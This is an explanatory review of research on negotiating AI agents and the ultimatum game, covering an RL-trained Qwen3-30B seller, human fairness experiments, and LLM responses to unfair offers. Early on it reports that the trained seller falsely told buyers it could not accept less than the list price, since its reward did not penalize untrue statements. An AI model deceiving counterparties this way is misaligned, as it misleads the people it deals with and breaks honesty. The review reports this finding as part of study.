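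The trained seller also began with the buyer who had made the highest opening bid, $10.45, but it asked for the full $34.99. The buyer went up to $18. The seller left that bid open and asked the second buyer for $34.99, but that buyer repeated an offer of $9.95. The third buyer answered the same request with a final offer of $10. After these three messages, the seller went back to the first buyer and asked for $34.99 again. The buyer offered $32.50, and the seller accepted. It made $13.75, or 84.7 per cent of the gap, and had two messages left.

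The two transcripts make the difference in choosing buyers look larger than it was. Both sellers started with the buyer who made the highest opening bid, although that bid carried no information. The researchers drew new budgets for each run, and the trained seller was lucky that this bid came from the richest buyer. The researchers read the rise to $18 as a sign of a large budget, but in the other transcript a buyer with only $25.40 also went up to $18. In its private reasoning, the seller noted only that $18 was the highest bid and hoped for another increase.

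But how the trained seller asked did matter. It told two of the buyers that it could not take less than $34.99 and told the third that this was its minimum. All three statements were untrue, and the reward formula did not penalize untrue statements.

### Contacting buyers and learning about them

Replies help a seller tell two buyers apart only if the buyers reply differently. Suppose the seller asks for $20. A buyer with $25 and a buyer with $40 can both afford that, and both would like to pay less, so both may offer $19, which doesn't help the seller learn who is richer. If the seller asks for $34.99 and refuses to lower its price, the first buyer can't bid more than $25, but the second can. For the caddy, the middle buyer never has more than $27.99, so a bid of $32.50 can only come from the richest.

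To use this test, the seller only has to keep refusing prices that the poorer buyers could pay and see who goes higher. It doesn't need to work out anyone's budget, and it never learned that the buyer who called $10 a final offer had $25.83.

Liu and colleagues tested the trained seller on 128 products not seen in training, with two sales of each, and compared it with 12 other models. The table shows six of the 13 sellers. GPT-5.1 is an OpenAI model that can work through a problem at length before it answers, and Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 are open models much larger than Qwen3-30B.

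| Seller | Reward | Deal rate | Share of the gap captured per deal | Buyers contacted | Deals with the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.580 | 82.8% | 70.0% | 2.47 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.123 | 68.0% | 18.1% | 2.94 | 38.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6, with reasoning | 0.077 | 63.8% | 12.8% | 2.20 | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.046 | 65.3% | 11.5% | 1.74 | 42.9% |
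| DeepSeek-V3.1, no reasoning | −0.041 | 53.9% | 19.2% | 2.38 | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | −0.151 | 35.5% | 4.8% | 2.39 | 57.1% |

GPT-5.1 with high reasoning contacted nearly every buyer and sold to the richest in 38.2 per cent of its deals. Training hardly changed how many buyers Qwen3-30B contacted (2.39 before and 2.47 after), but raised its share of deals with the richest buyer from 57.1 to 99.5 per cent.

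The poorest buyer often cannot cover the seller's cost, so the choice is usually between two buyers, and GPT-5.1 did worse than if it had picked between them at random. DeepSeek-V3.1 made 61.6 per cent of its deals with the middle buyer. If sellers took the first bid above their cost, that would explain a result near 50 per cent, because a rich buyer has no more reason to bid early than anyone else. It would not explain why the middle buyer got the item more often, and the experiment doesn't show the reason.

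GPT-5.1 earned a low reward partly because it chose the wrong buyer, but it also sold too cheaply whichever buyer it chose. If it captured its average of 18.1 per cent of the gap on the caddy, it would sell for $21.69, but the middle buyer's budget is always at least $22.74. A seller that always dealt with the middle buyer and got that buyer's full budget would capture about 41 per cent of the gap on this product, more than twice as much as GPT-5.1.

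Rule-breaking also lowered several scores. Llama-3.3-70B, an older open model, went below cost in 35.9 per cent of sales and scored −0.468. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning never went below cost, so such penalties do not explain the difference between 0.123 and 0.580.

All the sellers had the reward formula in their instructions. The trained seller had also practiced on these same buyers in thousands of sales, and in every sale at least one buyer could afford the list price. Holding out for that price was therefore safe, but a model new to the market couldn't know that. The test measures knowledge of this one market as well as bargaining skill.

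### When the list price may be out of reach

Liu and colleagues ran a second test in which holding out was riskier. It had five buyers and nine messages, and each buyer's budget could fall anywhere from 40 to 115 per cent of the list price, so in about a third of sales no buyer could pay the full list price. The buyers also chose their own opening bids, and each came from one of three stages in the training of the same buyer model.

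| Seller | Reward | Deal rate | Share of the gap captured per deal | Buyers contacted | Deals with the richest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.540 | 70.7% | 77.0% | 2.39 | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning | 0.400 | 95.1% | 42.1% | 3.83 | 46.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6, with reasoning | 0.300 | 96.0% | 31.3% | 1.51 | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 0.241 | 91.8% | 26.2% | 1.11 | 69.1% |

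The trained seller still earned the most, but its lead over GPT-5.1 fell from 0.457 to 0.140. The researchers attribute this to the opening bids. The richest buyer now made the highest opening bid in 63.7 per cent of sales, compared with 20 per cent by chance, so a seller could do well by simply following that bid. This is plausible, but the researchers changed the budgets, the buyers, the number of buyers and the number of messages at the same time, so the test cannot separate the effects.

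GPT-5.1 without reasoning usually talked to just one buyer, yet it made 69.1 per cent of its deals with the richest, which shows how useful the opening bids had become. The trained seller's share was 70.7 per cent, and with about 200 deals each, the difference could easily be chance. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning contacted more than three times as many buyers but picked the richest less often. In this market, the trained seller did better than the version without reasoning because it got better prices, capturing 77 per cent of the gap in each deal compared with 26 per cent.

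### The price of holding out

The trained seller got high prices but lost sales. Kimi-K2.6 closed 96 per cent of sales at a profit, so a profitable deal was nearly always available, and the trained seller missed about a quarter of those it could have made. In the first test, it had led on both deal rate and margin. Asking for the list price probably hurt its results more here because often no buyer could pay it.

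Whether the exchange is worth making depends on what happens to an unsold item. The reward formula counts a failed sale as 0, as if the principal could keep the item and lose nothing. Suppose instead that every failed sale costs the principal an amount *L*, measured as a share of the gap between cost and list price. The average results in the second test become

trained seller: 0.540 − 0.293*L*

GPT-5.1, high reasoning: 0.400 − 0.049*L*

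The two are equal when *L* is about 0.57, or $9.32 for the caddy. A principal who would lose more than that, perhaps because the goods spoil or storage is expensive, would do better with GPT-5.1. A principal who expects new buyers next week has a good outside option and even more reason to prefer the trained seller. The seller's training accounted for neither situation, and a principal who wanted a different balance would have to change the reward and retrain it.

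All the buyers were versions of a single model that had learned to bargain hard for a low price, which limits what we can conclude from either test. The three stages of training did produce different bargainers. On average they opened at 37, 31 and 35 per cent of the list price, and they kept between 64 and 71 per cent of the gap when they made a deal. But a person might leave when a seller repeats the same figure for the second time, or might open with a serious bid. A seller that treated serious bids like token ones would then lose good buyers.

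### Later models and several products

*Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping group, tested newer models on a harder task. The seller again has three buyers and seven messages, but now has three similar products to sell, and each buyer will take at most one. The seller can quote prices for several products in one message. Its reward is its total profit divided by what it would make by selling everything at list price.

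The richest buyer for a product is no longer always the right one. In one of their examples, a seller has three video recorders, and the buyers can pay these amounts:

| | Recorder 1 | Recorder 2 | Recorder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's cost | $55.99 | $100.00 | $42.07 |
| List price | $169.99 | $249.99 | $55.99 |
| Buyer 1 can pay | $147.60 | $193.57 | $45.66 |
| Buyer 2 can pay | $193.18 | $252.12 | $22.60 |
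| Buyer 3 can pay | $122.97 | $149.76 | $43.99 |

Buyer 2 can pay the most for either of the first two recorders but will buy only one. If Buyer 2 takes Recorder 1 and Buyer 1 takes Recorder 2, the seller can make at most $207.57 from the pair without going above list price. If the buyers swap recorders, it can make $241.60. All three buyers began by bidding less than cost for the cheapest recorder. The trained seller turned down Buyer 1's bid, offered the two expensive recorders instead, and accepted $140 for Recorder 1 in its second message, which left Buyer 2 free to buy Recorder 2.

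The software masked each buyer's opening prices only half of the time, so the bids revealed more than in the first study's main test. The trained seller, which also started out as Qwen3-30B, earned 0.407. Among the general models, Kimi-K2.6 earned the most with 0.379, followed by DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 0.369, while GPT-5.4 with high reasoning earned 0.309. Like the earlier models, the newer ones closed more deals than the trained seller but at lower margins. GPT-5.4 sold the most products, 78.1 per cent against the trained seller's 64.7 per cent, but captured 31.5 per cent of the total gap against the trained seller's 42.5 per cent.

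The trained seller's smaller lead in the follow-up doesn't show that newer models have nearly caught up. Kimi-K2.6 took part in both studies, earning 13 per cent as much as the trained seller in the first study's main test and 93 per cent as much in the follow-up. Because the model was the same, much of the change must come from the task, the clearer opening bids or how well training worked. Developers have also released stronger models than any tested in either study, and we can't infer from these results how those would do.

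The follow-up gives better evidence that the seller learned something general from training. The researchers tested it in six altered markets, with more buyers, more products, a type of product absent from training, or budgets that rose and fell together. The trained seller beat the best general model in all six by 0.089 to 0.135, compared with 0.028 in the familiar market. If it had only memorised the familiar market, its lead should have shrunk. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger market offers more good matches but is harder to coordinate, which would hurt the untrained models more. But the buyers still came from the same trained family.

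### Does agreeableness explain the low prices?

In the July study, Liu and colleagues blame the general models' poor results on how developers train them. After a language model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually adjust it towards replies that people rate highly. Raters tend to like helpful and pleasant answers, and the researchers argue that this makes a model too ready to concede. They cite earlier work that found language models to be agreeable in this way.

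The experiment does not show that training on human ratings is the cause. To test that, the researchers would need to have versions of one model that differ only in this training sell to the same buyers. They compared finished models from several developers, which differ in many other ways. They also showed that training on profit changes how Qwen3-30B sells, but this does not identify the cause either, because practice might have helped just as much if the model had only been unfamiliar with the market.

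Other explanations fit the results about as well. A general model lacked the information that one of the three buyers could always afford the list price, so taking a small but certain profit may have looked sensible. When the untrained seller accepted $19 for the caddy, its private reasoning was that the price was above its cost and secured a reward immediately. That sounds more like caution or short-sightedness than politeness, although a model's written reasoning does not always reliably show why it acted. Some models also sold below cost despite clear instructions not to, possibly because they failed to keep track of the rules. And the untrained Qwen3-30B closed only 35.5 per cent of sales in the first test, fewer than one might expect if its main fault were being too agreeable.

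In their September follow-up, Liu and colleagues are more cautious, calling the mismatch between general training and the seller's task "one possible contributor" to this behaviour.

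## How do people respond to unfair offers?

People's responses to similar offers help us judge whether an AI agent accepts poor terms too readily. Much of the evidence about people comes from the ultimatum game.

### What people offer and refuse

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first ultimatum-game experiment in 1982, using sums of 4 to 10 German marks. According to Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics*, first-time proposers offered 37 per cent of the sum on average, and 7 of 21 offered half. One responder turned down 1.20 marks out of 4. When experienced players took part a week later, the average offer fell to 32 per cent, only two proposers offered half, and responders refused 5 of the 21 offers.

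*Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40 per cent of the sum and responders refused 16 per cent of offers. A later meta-analysis, Tisserand's *Ultimatum game*, put the average offer at 42.3 per cent.

The 16 per cent figure is a poor guide to how people treat very low offers, because proposers rarely make such offers. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) pooled 875 offers from earlier experiments. About 71 per cent were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, and only about 4 per cent were below 20 per cent. Responders often refused low offers, and the lower the offer, the more often they refused it.

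People are somewhat more willing to accept an offer when the sum being divided is larger. Oosterbeek and colleagues estimate that raising the sum by 1 per cent of a country's annual income per head lowers the refusal rate by about one percentage point. But proposers remain fairly generous even when a lot of money is at stake. In an experiment by Cameron in Indonesia, players divided a sum worth three months' income, and 57 per cent of proposers offered between 40 and 50 per cent of it.

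When researchers asked responders to name their lowest acceptable offer before seeing a real one, the refusal rate was about 13 percentage points higher than when responders reacted to an actual offer, after Oosterbeek and colleagues adjusted for other differences. People's stated minimums and their responses to actual offers are therefore not interchangeable as benchmarks.

### How much societies differ

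The averages hide large differences between places, as these results from the meta-analysis show.

| Place | Number of results | Average offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru | 1 | 26% | 4.8% |
| Bolivia | 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Eastern United States | 22 | 40.5% | 17.2% |
| Papua New Guinea | 2 | 40.5% | 33.5% |
| Paraguay | 1 | 51% | 0% |

Henrich studied the Machiguenga, a people of the Peruvian Amazon. Proposers there offered about a quarter of the sum, and responders refused only one of 21 offers. In Papua New Guinea, responders refused twice as often as in the eastern United States, although the average offer was the same in both places.

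Henrich and colleagues later compared 15 small-scale societies and again found large differences. Proposers tended to offer more in societies where people rely more on market exchange. This counts against the idea that trading teaches people to keep as much as they can, although the comparison can't show that markets caused the larger offers.

National averages should also be read with caution, because most cross-country studies test people in only one city per country. One study found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, and another found the reverse. Oosterbeek and colleagues found no significant differences in offers across broad world regions, but they found some in refusals.

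### The cost of having less

Fehr and Schmidt explain refusals by inequity aversion, a preference for which unequal outcomes are a cost. If one player receives *x* and the other receives *y*, the first player's utility is

*U* = *x* − *a* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *b* × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

The number *a* measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and *b* how much the player dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is at least 0, less than 1 and no larger than *a*. A purely selfish player has *a* = *b* = 0.

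Suppose the proposer offers a share *s* that is less than half. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps 1 − *s*, so the responder is behind by 1 − 2*s* and gets a utility of *s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*). If the responder refuses, both players have nothing and the utility is 0. Accepting is at least as good as refusing when *s*(1 + 2*a*) is at least *a*, so the lowest acceptable share is

*s* = *a*/(1 + 2*a*)

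| Dislike of being behind, *a* | Lowest acceptable share | What the proposer must lose for each $1 the responder gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | $3.00 |
| 1 | 33.3% | $2.00 |
| 4 | 44.4% | $1.25 |

The limit never reaches half, however large *a* is. Offers of half or more are always worth accepting because, with *b* below 1, the responder's dislike of being ahead never outweighs the value of the money. CORE Econ's formula for the responder's minimum, described in the opening section, gives the same limits if its *R* is twice *a*.

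A selfish proposer may also make a decent offer out of fear of refusal. Suppose that 40 per cent of responders are selfish, 30 per cent have *a* = 0.5 and 30 per cent have *a* = 1. A proposer with $100 who offers $1 keeps $99 only if the responder is selfish, for an average gain of $39.60. Offering $25 raises the average gain to $52.50. Every responder accepts an offer just above $33.33, which leaves the proposer with nearly $67. Generous offers alone therefore don't show that the proposer cares about fairness.

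### Why the proposer's choices matter

The formula uses only the amounts of money, so it gives the same result whether the proposer chose an unequal split or had no fairer option. To test whether people respond in the same way, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) gave proposers only two options. Responders refused an offer of 2 out of 10 more often when the proposer could have offered 5 than when the only alternative was to offer nothing. Some refused even when the proposer had no choice, so they were also reacting to the outcome itself.

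Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter. They left intentions out of their formula because Rabin's existing theory, which included them, applied only to a limited class of two-player games and did not work for markets. Their simpler formula covers any number of players but omits part of what people object to. A human seller might resent Carla's $115 offer for the bicycle less after learning that she could afford only $120.

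### What competition does to the split

Competition can push the split far from equal, even among people who reject unequal splits when they bargain one to one. Roth and colleagues (1991) had nine proposers compete for one responder in Pittsburgh, Tokyo, Jerusalem and Ljubljana. The proposers all made their offers at once, and the responder could accept or refuse only the highest. After five or six rounds, the responder got essentially the whole sum in every city, although offers in the ordinary ultimatum game had differed substantially between cities.

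Inequity aversion does not stop proposers from outbidding one another. A proposer who loses gets nothing while the responder and another proposer divide the money. By bidding slightly more, the loser could have won some of the money and ended up ahead of the other proposers instead of behind the winner.

In the experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues, responders facing only two proposers averaged roughly 75 per cent, well short of the 98 per cent or more that theory predicts for players who make no mistakes. The researchers attribute the gap to people making mistakes. If a rival often bids too little, a proposer can win without offering nearly everything.

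Competition among responders has the opposite effect. In an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière, several responders each stated the lowest share they would accept from one proposer. By the fifth round the average minimum was below 5 per cent of the sum, and 71 per cent of responders set theirs at zero. Proposers, who did not know these minimums, offered 15 per cent on average. Fehr and Schmidt point out that this was one study with few independent observations and offers were still falling when it ended. Fischbacher and colleagues got a similar result with five responders, whose average share was 12 to 14 per cent.

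### Why one refusal cannot prevent inequality

Fehr and Schmidt's utility function explains why even people who strongly dislike inequality accept such offers. With more than two players, the function averages the gaps between a player's money and each other player's. Suppose a proposer has $100 and offers $10 to two responders, with chance deciding who gets it if both accept. The table shows the utility of a responder with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

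| This responder's choice | If the other refuses | If the other accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | −50 |
| Accept | −30 | −40 |

If the other responder refuses, this one can still make the payoffs equal by refusing too. But if the other accepts, the proposer keeps $90 whatever this responder does. Refusing then leaves this responder $90 behind the proposer and $10 behind the other responder, an average of $50, which gives a utility of −50. Accepting gives an even chance of winning the $10, with a utility of −30, or losing, with a utility of −50. Accepting is therefore better, with an average utility of −40.

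The same holds for any positive offer below half. Measure the money as a share of the sum, and suppose the other responder accepts a share *s*. This responder's utility from refusing, or from accepting and losing the draw, is −*a*/2. Winning the draw gives

*s* − *a*(1 − 2*s*)/2 − *bs*/2

which is better by *s*(1 + *a* − *b*/2). Because *b* is less than 1, that amount is always positive. It also grows with *a*, so someone who hates being behind has more reason to accept.

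Each responder has to guess what the other will do. In the $10 example, a responder who accepts gains 10 if the other also accepts and loses 30 if the other refuses, so accepting is better when the other is more than 75 per cent likely to accept. If both responders care enough about fairness and each trusts the other to refuse, they can still hold out for more.

Responders find it harder to hold out for a better offer as their number grows. With *m* identical responders who don't mind being ahead, the highest minimum they can maintain together is *a*/(*m* + 2*a*).

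| Responders | Highest minimum if *a* = 0.5 | Highest minimum if *a* = 1 | Average share in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 33.3% | 42% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 25% | about 20% |
| 5 | 8.3% | 14.3% | 12–14% |

The last column gives the responders' average share in Fischbacher and colleagues' experiment. These are accepted offers, not minimums, so they need not match the other columns, but they fall in the same way. In a mixed group, the responder who minds inequality least sets the limit for everyone, so one selfish responder brings it down to zero.

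More responders also help the proposer because an offer fails only if all of them refuse it. If half of all responders refuse anything below 30 per cent, a lower offer fails half the time with one responder, a quarter of the time with two and about 3 per cent of the time with five, even if nobody changes their minimum.

### Could mistakes explain the refusals?

Selfish people might also refuse low offers by mistake, because a mistake costs them little when the offer is small. Fischbacher and colleagues could separate this explanation from fairness because the two predict opposite effects of competition. When a responder has rivals, accepting brings only a chance of getting the money, so refusing by mistake costs less on average. Selfish responders should therefore refuse a given offer more often as the number of rivals grows. In the experiment, responders refused it less often, as the fairness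 model predicts.

The link between responders' beliefs about their rivals and their own refusals also fits the fairness model, although some of that link may exist because people who plan to accept assume that others will too. Fischbacher and colleagues found stronger support for the model when they used it to predict offers. They kept the mix of fairness preferences that Fehr and Schmidt had estimated from earlier ultimatum games and added an allowance for mistakes. Their predictions came close to the average offer in all four versions of their experiment.

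Someone who refuses an offer of 20 per cent when bargaining alone may therefore accept 10 per cent when competing with rivals, without caring any less about fairness. A valid comparison between people and an AI agent must give both the same number of rivals.

### When people can still punish a bad deal

According to Fehr and Schmidt, competition makes fairness irrelevant only if none of the competing players can punish the other side by destroying some of the surplus. Workers can often punish an employer this way, by accepting a low wage and then putting in less effort. Fischbacher and colleagues cite experiments in which competition for jobs had little effect on wages when workers could choose their effort.

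The right to withdraw from a deal can have a similar effect. Fehr and Schmidt proposed testing their theory in a market where several proposers compete, the responder picks any offer, and the chosen proposer can then cancel the deal, leaving everyone with nothing. They did not report having run the test. In such a market, a responder may do better to accept half than to accept 80 per cent from a proposer who resents the terms and might withdraw. Similarly, a negotiating agent may do better to avoid offers that leave the other side with almost nothing if that side still has to deliver the goods.

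### Comparing two offers

People may refuse an offer because someone else has made a better one, even when they could accept both. In *Simultaneous but independent ultimatum game*, Otto and Dittmer (2018) gave responders offers from two proposers at once, in two formally independent games. Responders refused an offer more often when it was the lower of the two.

Refusing the lower offer did nothing to secure the better one, so the better offer was not an outside option. Responders may have used it as a standard of fairness, or they may have wanted to make the proposers compete in later rounds. Proposers did adapt to each other's offers over time when those offers were public. Human sellers in parallel negotiations might likewise turn down a profitable sale because another buyer paid more, even if they have enough stock for both. An agent whose only goal is its principal's profit would usually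 accept both offers.

### Offers from machines

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found no sign that people are more forgiving when a machine makes the offer, though they might be if they object partly to a proposer's intentions. Participants recruited online divided 10 units of money, and an early version of ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for the other person. Responders wanted at least 4.17 units when ChatGPT made the offer and 4.12 when a person did. The difference is statistically detectable but is only half a per cent of the sum.

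In this experiment, another participant received the money that ChatGPT won, so refusing an unfair offer still took money from a person. Responders might react differently if no person received the program's winnings. They also had to state in advance the lowest offer they would accept, which tends to produce more refusals, so comparing the two figures is more informative than looking at either one alone.

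Dealing with ChatGPT instead of a person changed people's offers more than the minimum they would accept. They offered 4.81 units when a person would respond and 4.53 when ChatGPT would. In a questionnaire, they also reported caring less about equality when an AI decided for the other person. When they didn't know whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, they behaved much as they did with people. An agent that identifies itself as an AI may therefore receive slightly worse offers, although the participants played without feedback and so couldn't learn how ChatGPT behaved.

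These reactions may depend on culture. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compared about 600 people in Japan with about 600 in the United States in two games of trust and cooperation. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. Neither game was an ultimatum game, so the comparison doesn't show whether the two groups would also refuse different offers.

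### Refusing in order to teach an AI

People also respond differently to offers when they think an AI will learn from their choices. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five ultimatum-game experiments in which participants accepted or refused splits proposed by other people or by an AI. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6, according to WashU, the researchers' university. The researchers told some participants that their choices would train an AI proposer. These participants were more likely to refuse unfair splits, even when refusing cost them money.

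Refusing low offers could make sense while an AI is being trained on people's responses, because it may learn to make better offers later. But participants kept refusing low offers after the researchers told them that the training had ended, perhaps more out of habit than calculation.

This result complicates training agents on human choices. If a developer tells people that their refusals will train an agent, the agent may learn a stricter standard of fairness than those people apply when playing only for money.

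## How do AI agents respond to unfair offers?

An AI agent's response to a low offer depends on how it learned the game. Some agents learn by playing it thousands of times for reward, while language models usually read the rules once and then answer.

### Learning from one's own payoff

Suppose an agent repeatedly plays the responder in the ultimatum game, and its only reward is the money it receives. Each game has a new proposer who knows nothing about the agent. The agent estimates the value of accepting and of refusing each size of offer, and after every game it moves the relevant estimate a little towards the reward it got. Refusing always brings $0 and accepting $5 always brings $5, so the agent learns to accept $5. It learns to accept $1 out of $100 in the same way. The proposer's $99 makes no difference because it is not part of the agent's reward.

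Low offers take longer to learn, however. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent accepts an offer of *y* with probability *p*, and training adjusts an internal number that sets *p*. The expected reward is *py*, and each game pushes the internal number up, on average, in proportion to

*p*(1 − *p*)*y*

At the same *p*, a $50 offer pushes the agent toward accepting 25 times as strongly as a $2 offer does, so the agent needs about 25 times as many games with the $2 offer to become equally willing to accept it. After a short training run, it may still refuse $2 nearly half the time, which an observer could mistake for a sense of fairness. Longer training would distinguish a sense of fairness from too little training, because refusals caused by too little training fade as training continues.

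If the proposer is also learning, repeated rejections may lead it to stop making low offers before the responder learns to accept them. Two purely selfish learners can then settle on fairly generous splits, at least for a while.

### When refusing earns something

The same agent has a reason to refuse if later proposers can find out that it did. Suppose proposers offer $10 to a responder who is known to accept $10, and $40 to one who is known to have refused it. With one more game to come, accepting both times earns $20, while refusing now and accepting next time earns $40. Nowak, Page and Sigmund modelled this effect in 2000, in *Fairness versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*. In their model, successful strategies spread through a population without the players doing any reasoning. Fair splits evolved when proposers could learn something about the deals a responder had accepted before.

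A reward-trained agent can learn this only if its training connects the later gain to the earlier refusal. If the designer treats each negotiation as a separate episode, the agent gets no credit for the $40 and keeps accepting $10, even in a market where everyone can see its record. The seller that Liu and colleagues trained did learn to turn down profitable bids, but the better bid came within the same sale, which had a single reward.

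A designer can also build fairness into the reward. If the agent is rewarded with Fehr and Schmidt's utility instead of money, the smallest offer it accepts after training should be the minimum given by their formula, which is a third of the sum when *a* = 1. Hughes and colleagues used a related reward in *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas* (2018), where agents lost reward for earning less or more than the others. Those agents shared resources that could run out and did not play the ultimatum game, so the study shows that agents can be trained on such a reward, but not how a responder trained on it would react to unfair offers.

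Whoever adds such a term decides how much of the principal's money the agent may give up to reject an unequal split. With *a* = 1, an agent offered $30 out of $100 refuses, and the principal loses $30. If nobody learns of the refusal, the principal gets nothing in return.

### The lowest offer a language model will take

A language model has no payoff of its own in these games, and its developers usually have not trained it on them. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models what they would accept. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, the large open model DeepSeek-V3, and two much smaller open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

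The researchers told each model that it was a helpful assistant, invited it to play a game, and explained the rules for dividing $100. They gave an example in which the responder accepts $40, then asked for the smallest amount the model would accept as responder. They collected 100 valid answers from each model and compared them with people's answers from an earlier study.

GPT-4o answered $1 all 100 times. Llama and Qwen also accepted significantly less than people did. DeepSeek was the only model that did not.

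These 100 answers are not like answers from 100 people. Measured on a common scale across the study's five decisions, which came from four games, people's answers varied about four times as much as GPT-4o's. Llama's answers varied almost as much as people's.

The researchers also ran a kind of Turing test, in which they drew one answer from the model and one from a person and checked which was more typical of people. GPT-4o passed in every game, so $1 can't have been a rare answer among the human responders. But people's answers vary, so a proposer who offers a stranger $1 risks losing $99. The risk is much smaller if the proposer knows that the stranger's agent runs on GPT-4o with this prompt.

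### Generous and undemanding

GPT-4o also played the dictator game, in which one player divides the money and the other has no say. It gave away $50 every time. Fehr and Schmidt's model can't easily explain both this and a minimum of $1.

Take a dictator who gives away a share *g* of no more than half. The dictator's utility is

(1 − *g*) − *b*(1 − 2*g*)

and each extra dollar given away costs $1 but also reduces the dictator's lead by $2. Giving half is therefore best only if *b*, the dislike of being ahead, is at least 0.5. A responder who accepts $1 out of $100 must have a dislike of being behind, *a*, of no more than 0.01/0.98, or about 0.01. But the model takes *a* to be at least as large as *b*, so somebody with *b* = 0.5 would refuse anything below $25.

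GPT-4o's answers fit the opposite pattern, in which getting more than the other player is a serious drawback and getting $98 less hardly matters. A principal who cares only about money would be satisfied with GPT-4o as the responder in a single anonymous game, since $1 is better than nothing, but not as the dictator.

### Agents told to be greedy, fair or selfless

Developers can also assign an agent a character. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, told language models to be greedy, fair or selfless and had them bargain with each other over $10. Each of six models played ten games for every combination of nine character pairings and five styles of reasoning, 2,700 games in total.

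If a player refused an offer, the game continued to another round, and both players got nothing only if they had not agreed by the fifth round. An early refusal was therefore closer to ordinary haggling than to a refusal in the one-shot game, where the responder gives up whatever was offered.

The character assigned to an agent strongly affected how it negotiated. Two fair agents always reached a deal, almost always immediately and on equal terms. Greedy proposers opened with a greedy strategy in 896 of 899 games, and selfless proposers opened with a generous one in 740 of 899.

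But the agents with extreme characters behaved more mildly than the researchers had expected. Greedy proposers ended up with 60 to 64 per cent of the money on average, while the researchers' norm was at least 70 per cent. This comparison is only approximate, because the norm applied to opening proposals and a proposer may have to lower its demand after a refusal. But greedy agents' opening proposals also strayed further from the norm than fair agents' did. When selfless responders accepted an offer they had labelled unfavourable, it was worth $4.37 on average, not far below half.

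Yadav and colleagues set these norms themselves, drawing on earlier experiments. They did not measure what people do when told to be greedy, so "mild" here means mild compared with those norms.

The researchers also tested whether reasoning about other minds helps. Some agents answered directly, some reasoned step by step, and others first wrote down their own beliefs, desires and intentions, the other player's, or both. Responders that considered both minds accepted offers closer to the norms than those that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. But when the researchers reanalysed the data to allow for similarities between repeated games, most effects of reasoning style disappeared, while the effects of assigned character largely held. The experiment is therefore good evidence that assigning a character in the prompt changes what an agent accepts, but only weak evidence that thinking about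 the proposer has an effect.

### Sadness and disgust

People refuse unfair offers more often when an experimenter has first made them sad or disgusted. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested whether language models do the same. They used 47 unfair offers, covering every whole-dollar amount below half of pots of $5 to $15. The model had to answer each offer with a single word, accept or reject.

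The researchers induced the emotions either by priming, in which text in the prompt asks the model to simulate a feeling, or by leaving the prompt unchanged and adding a set of numbers meant to represent the emotion to the model's internal activations. They tested several sizes of the open models Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3, in some cases both with and without written reasoning before the answer.

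Sadness and disgust raised refusals in most of the models. The clear exception was Olmo3-7B-Instruct, whose refusals rose less or moved the wrong way.

A primed model kept reasoning calmly and treated the emotion as an instruction. In the researchers' example, the model works out that gambling has the higher expected value, then declines because the user wants it to show fear. When the researchers changed the activations instead, the reasoning itself took on an emotional tone. Priming also tended to overshoot. In the gambling tests, priming Qwen3-4B with even mild fear stopped it from gambling almost entirely, whereas changing the activations had smaller, more gradual and less reliable effects.

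### Does steering reveal a preference?

These results show that changing a model's prompt or activations can change how often it refuses offers, but they don't show that the model has a preference about fairness that the emotion strengthens. A model primed with sadness could be refusing as an actor playing a sad character might, because sad people are known to refuse. The effect of changing the activations is harder to explain as acting, since the prompt doesn't mention a feeling. But the added direction represents whatever the model associates with sadness, which may include accounts of how sad people behave in experiments.

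Which offers a model refuses would be more informative than how many it refuses. Suppose sadness raised a model's dislike of being behind from *a* = 0.2 to *a* = 0.5. With $15 to divide, the smallest share it would accept would rise from $2.14 to $3.75. It would start refusing $3, but it would still refuse $1 and $2 and accept anything from $4 to $7. If the steering merely disrupted the model's judgement, refusals might rise at every level, including $7. Tak and colleagues measure the rejection rate averaged over all offers, which can't distinguish these two effects.

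If a model has a stable preference about shares, the minimum it accepts should also grow in proportion to the pot. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) has a suitable design for testing this. It varies the pot from 2 to 10, repeats each game 100 times, and records the lowest offer that the model accepts more than half the time. A model with *a* = 0.5 should reject less than a quarter of the pot, so its minimum, rounded up to a whole number, should be 2 out of 5 and 3 out of 10. A model that accepts 1 from any pot is accepting 20 per cent of a pot of 5 but 10 per cent of a pot of 10, which is inconsistent with a stable preference about shares.

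Pots this small give only a rough estimate of *a*. A model that refuses 2 out of 10 and accepts 3 could have an *a* anywhere between 0.33 and 0.75. With a pot of 2, the only possible offers are nothing, half and everything, so the game can't test how the model responds to a small positive share.
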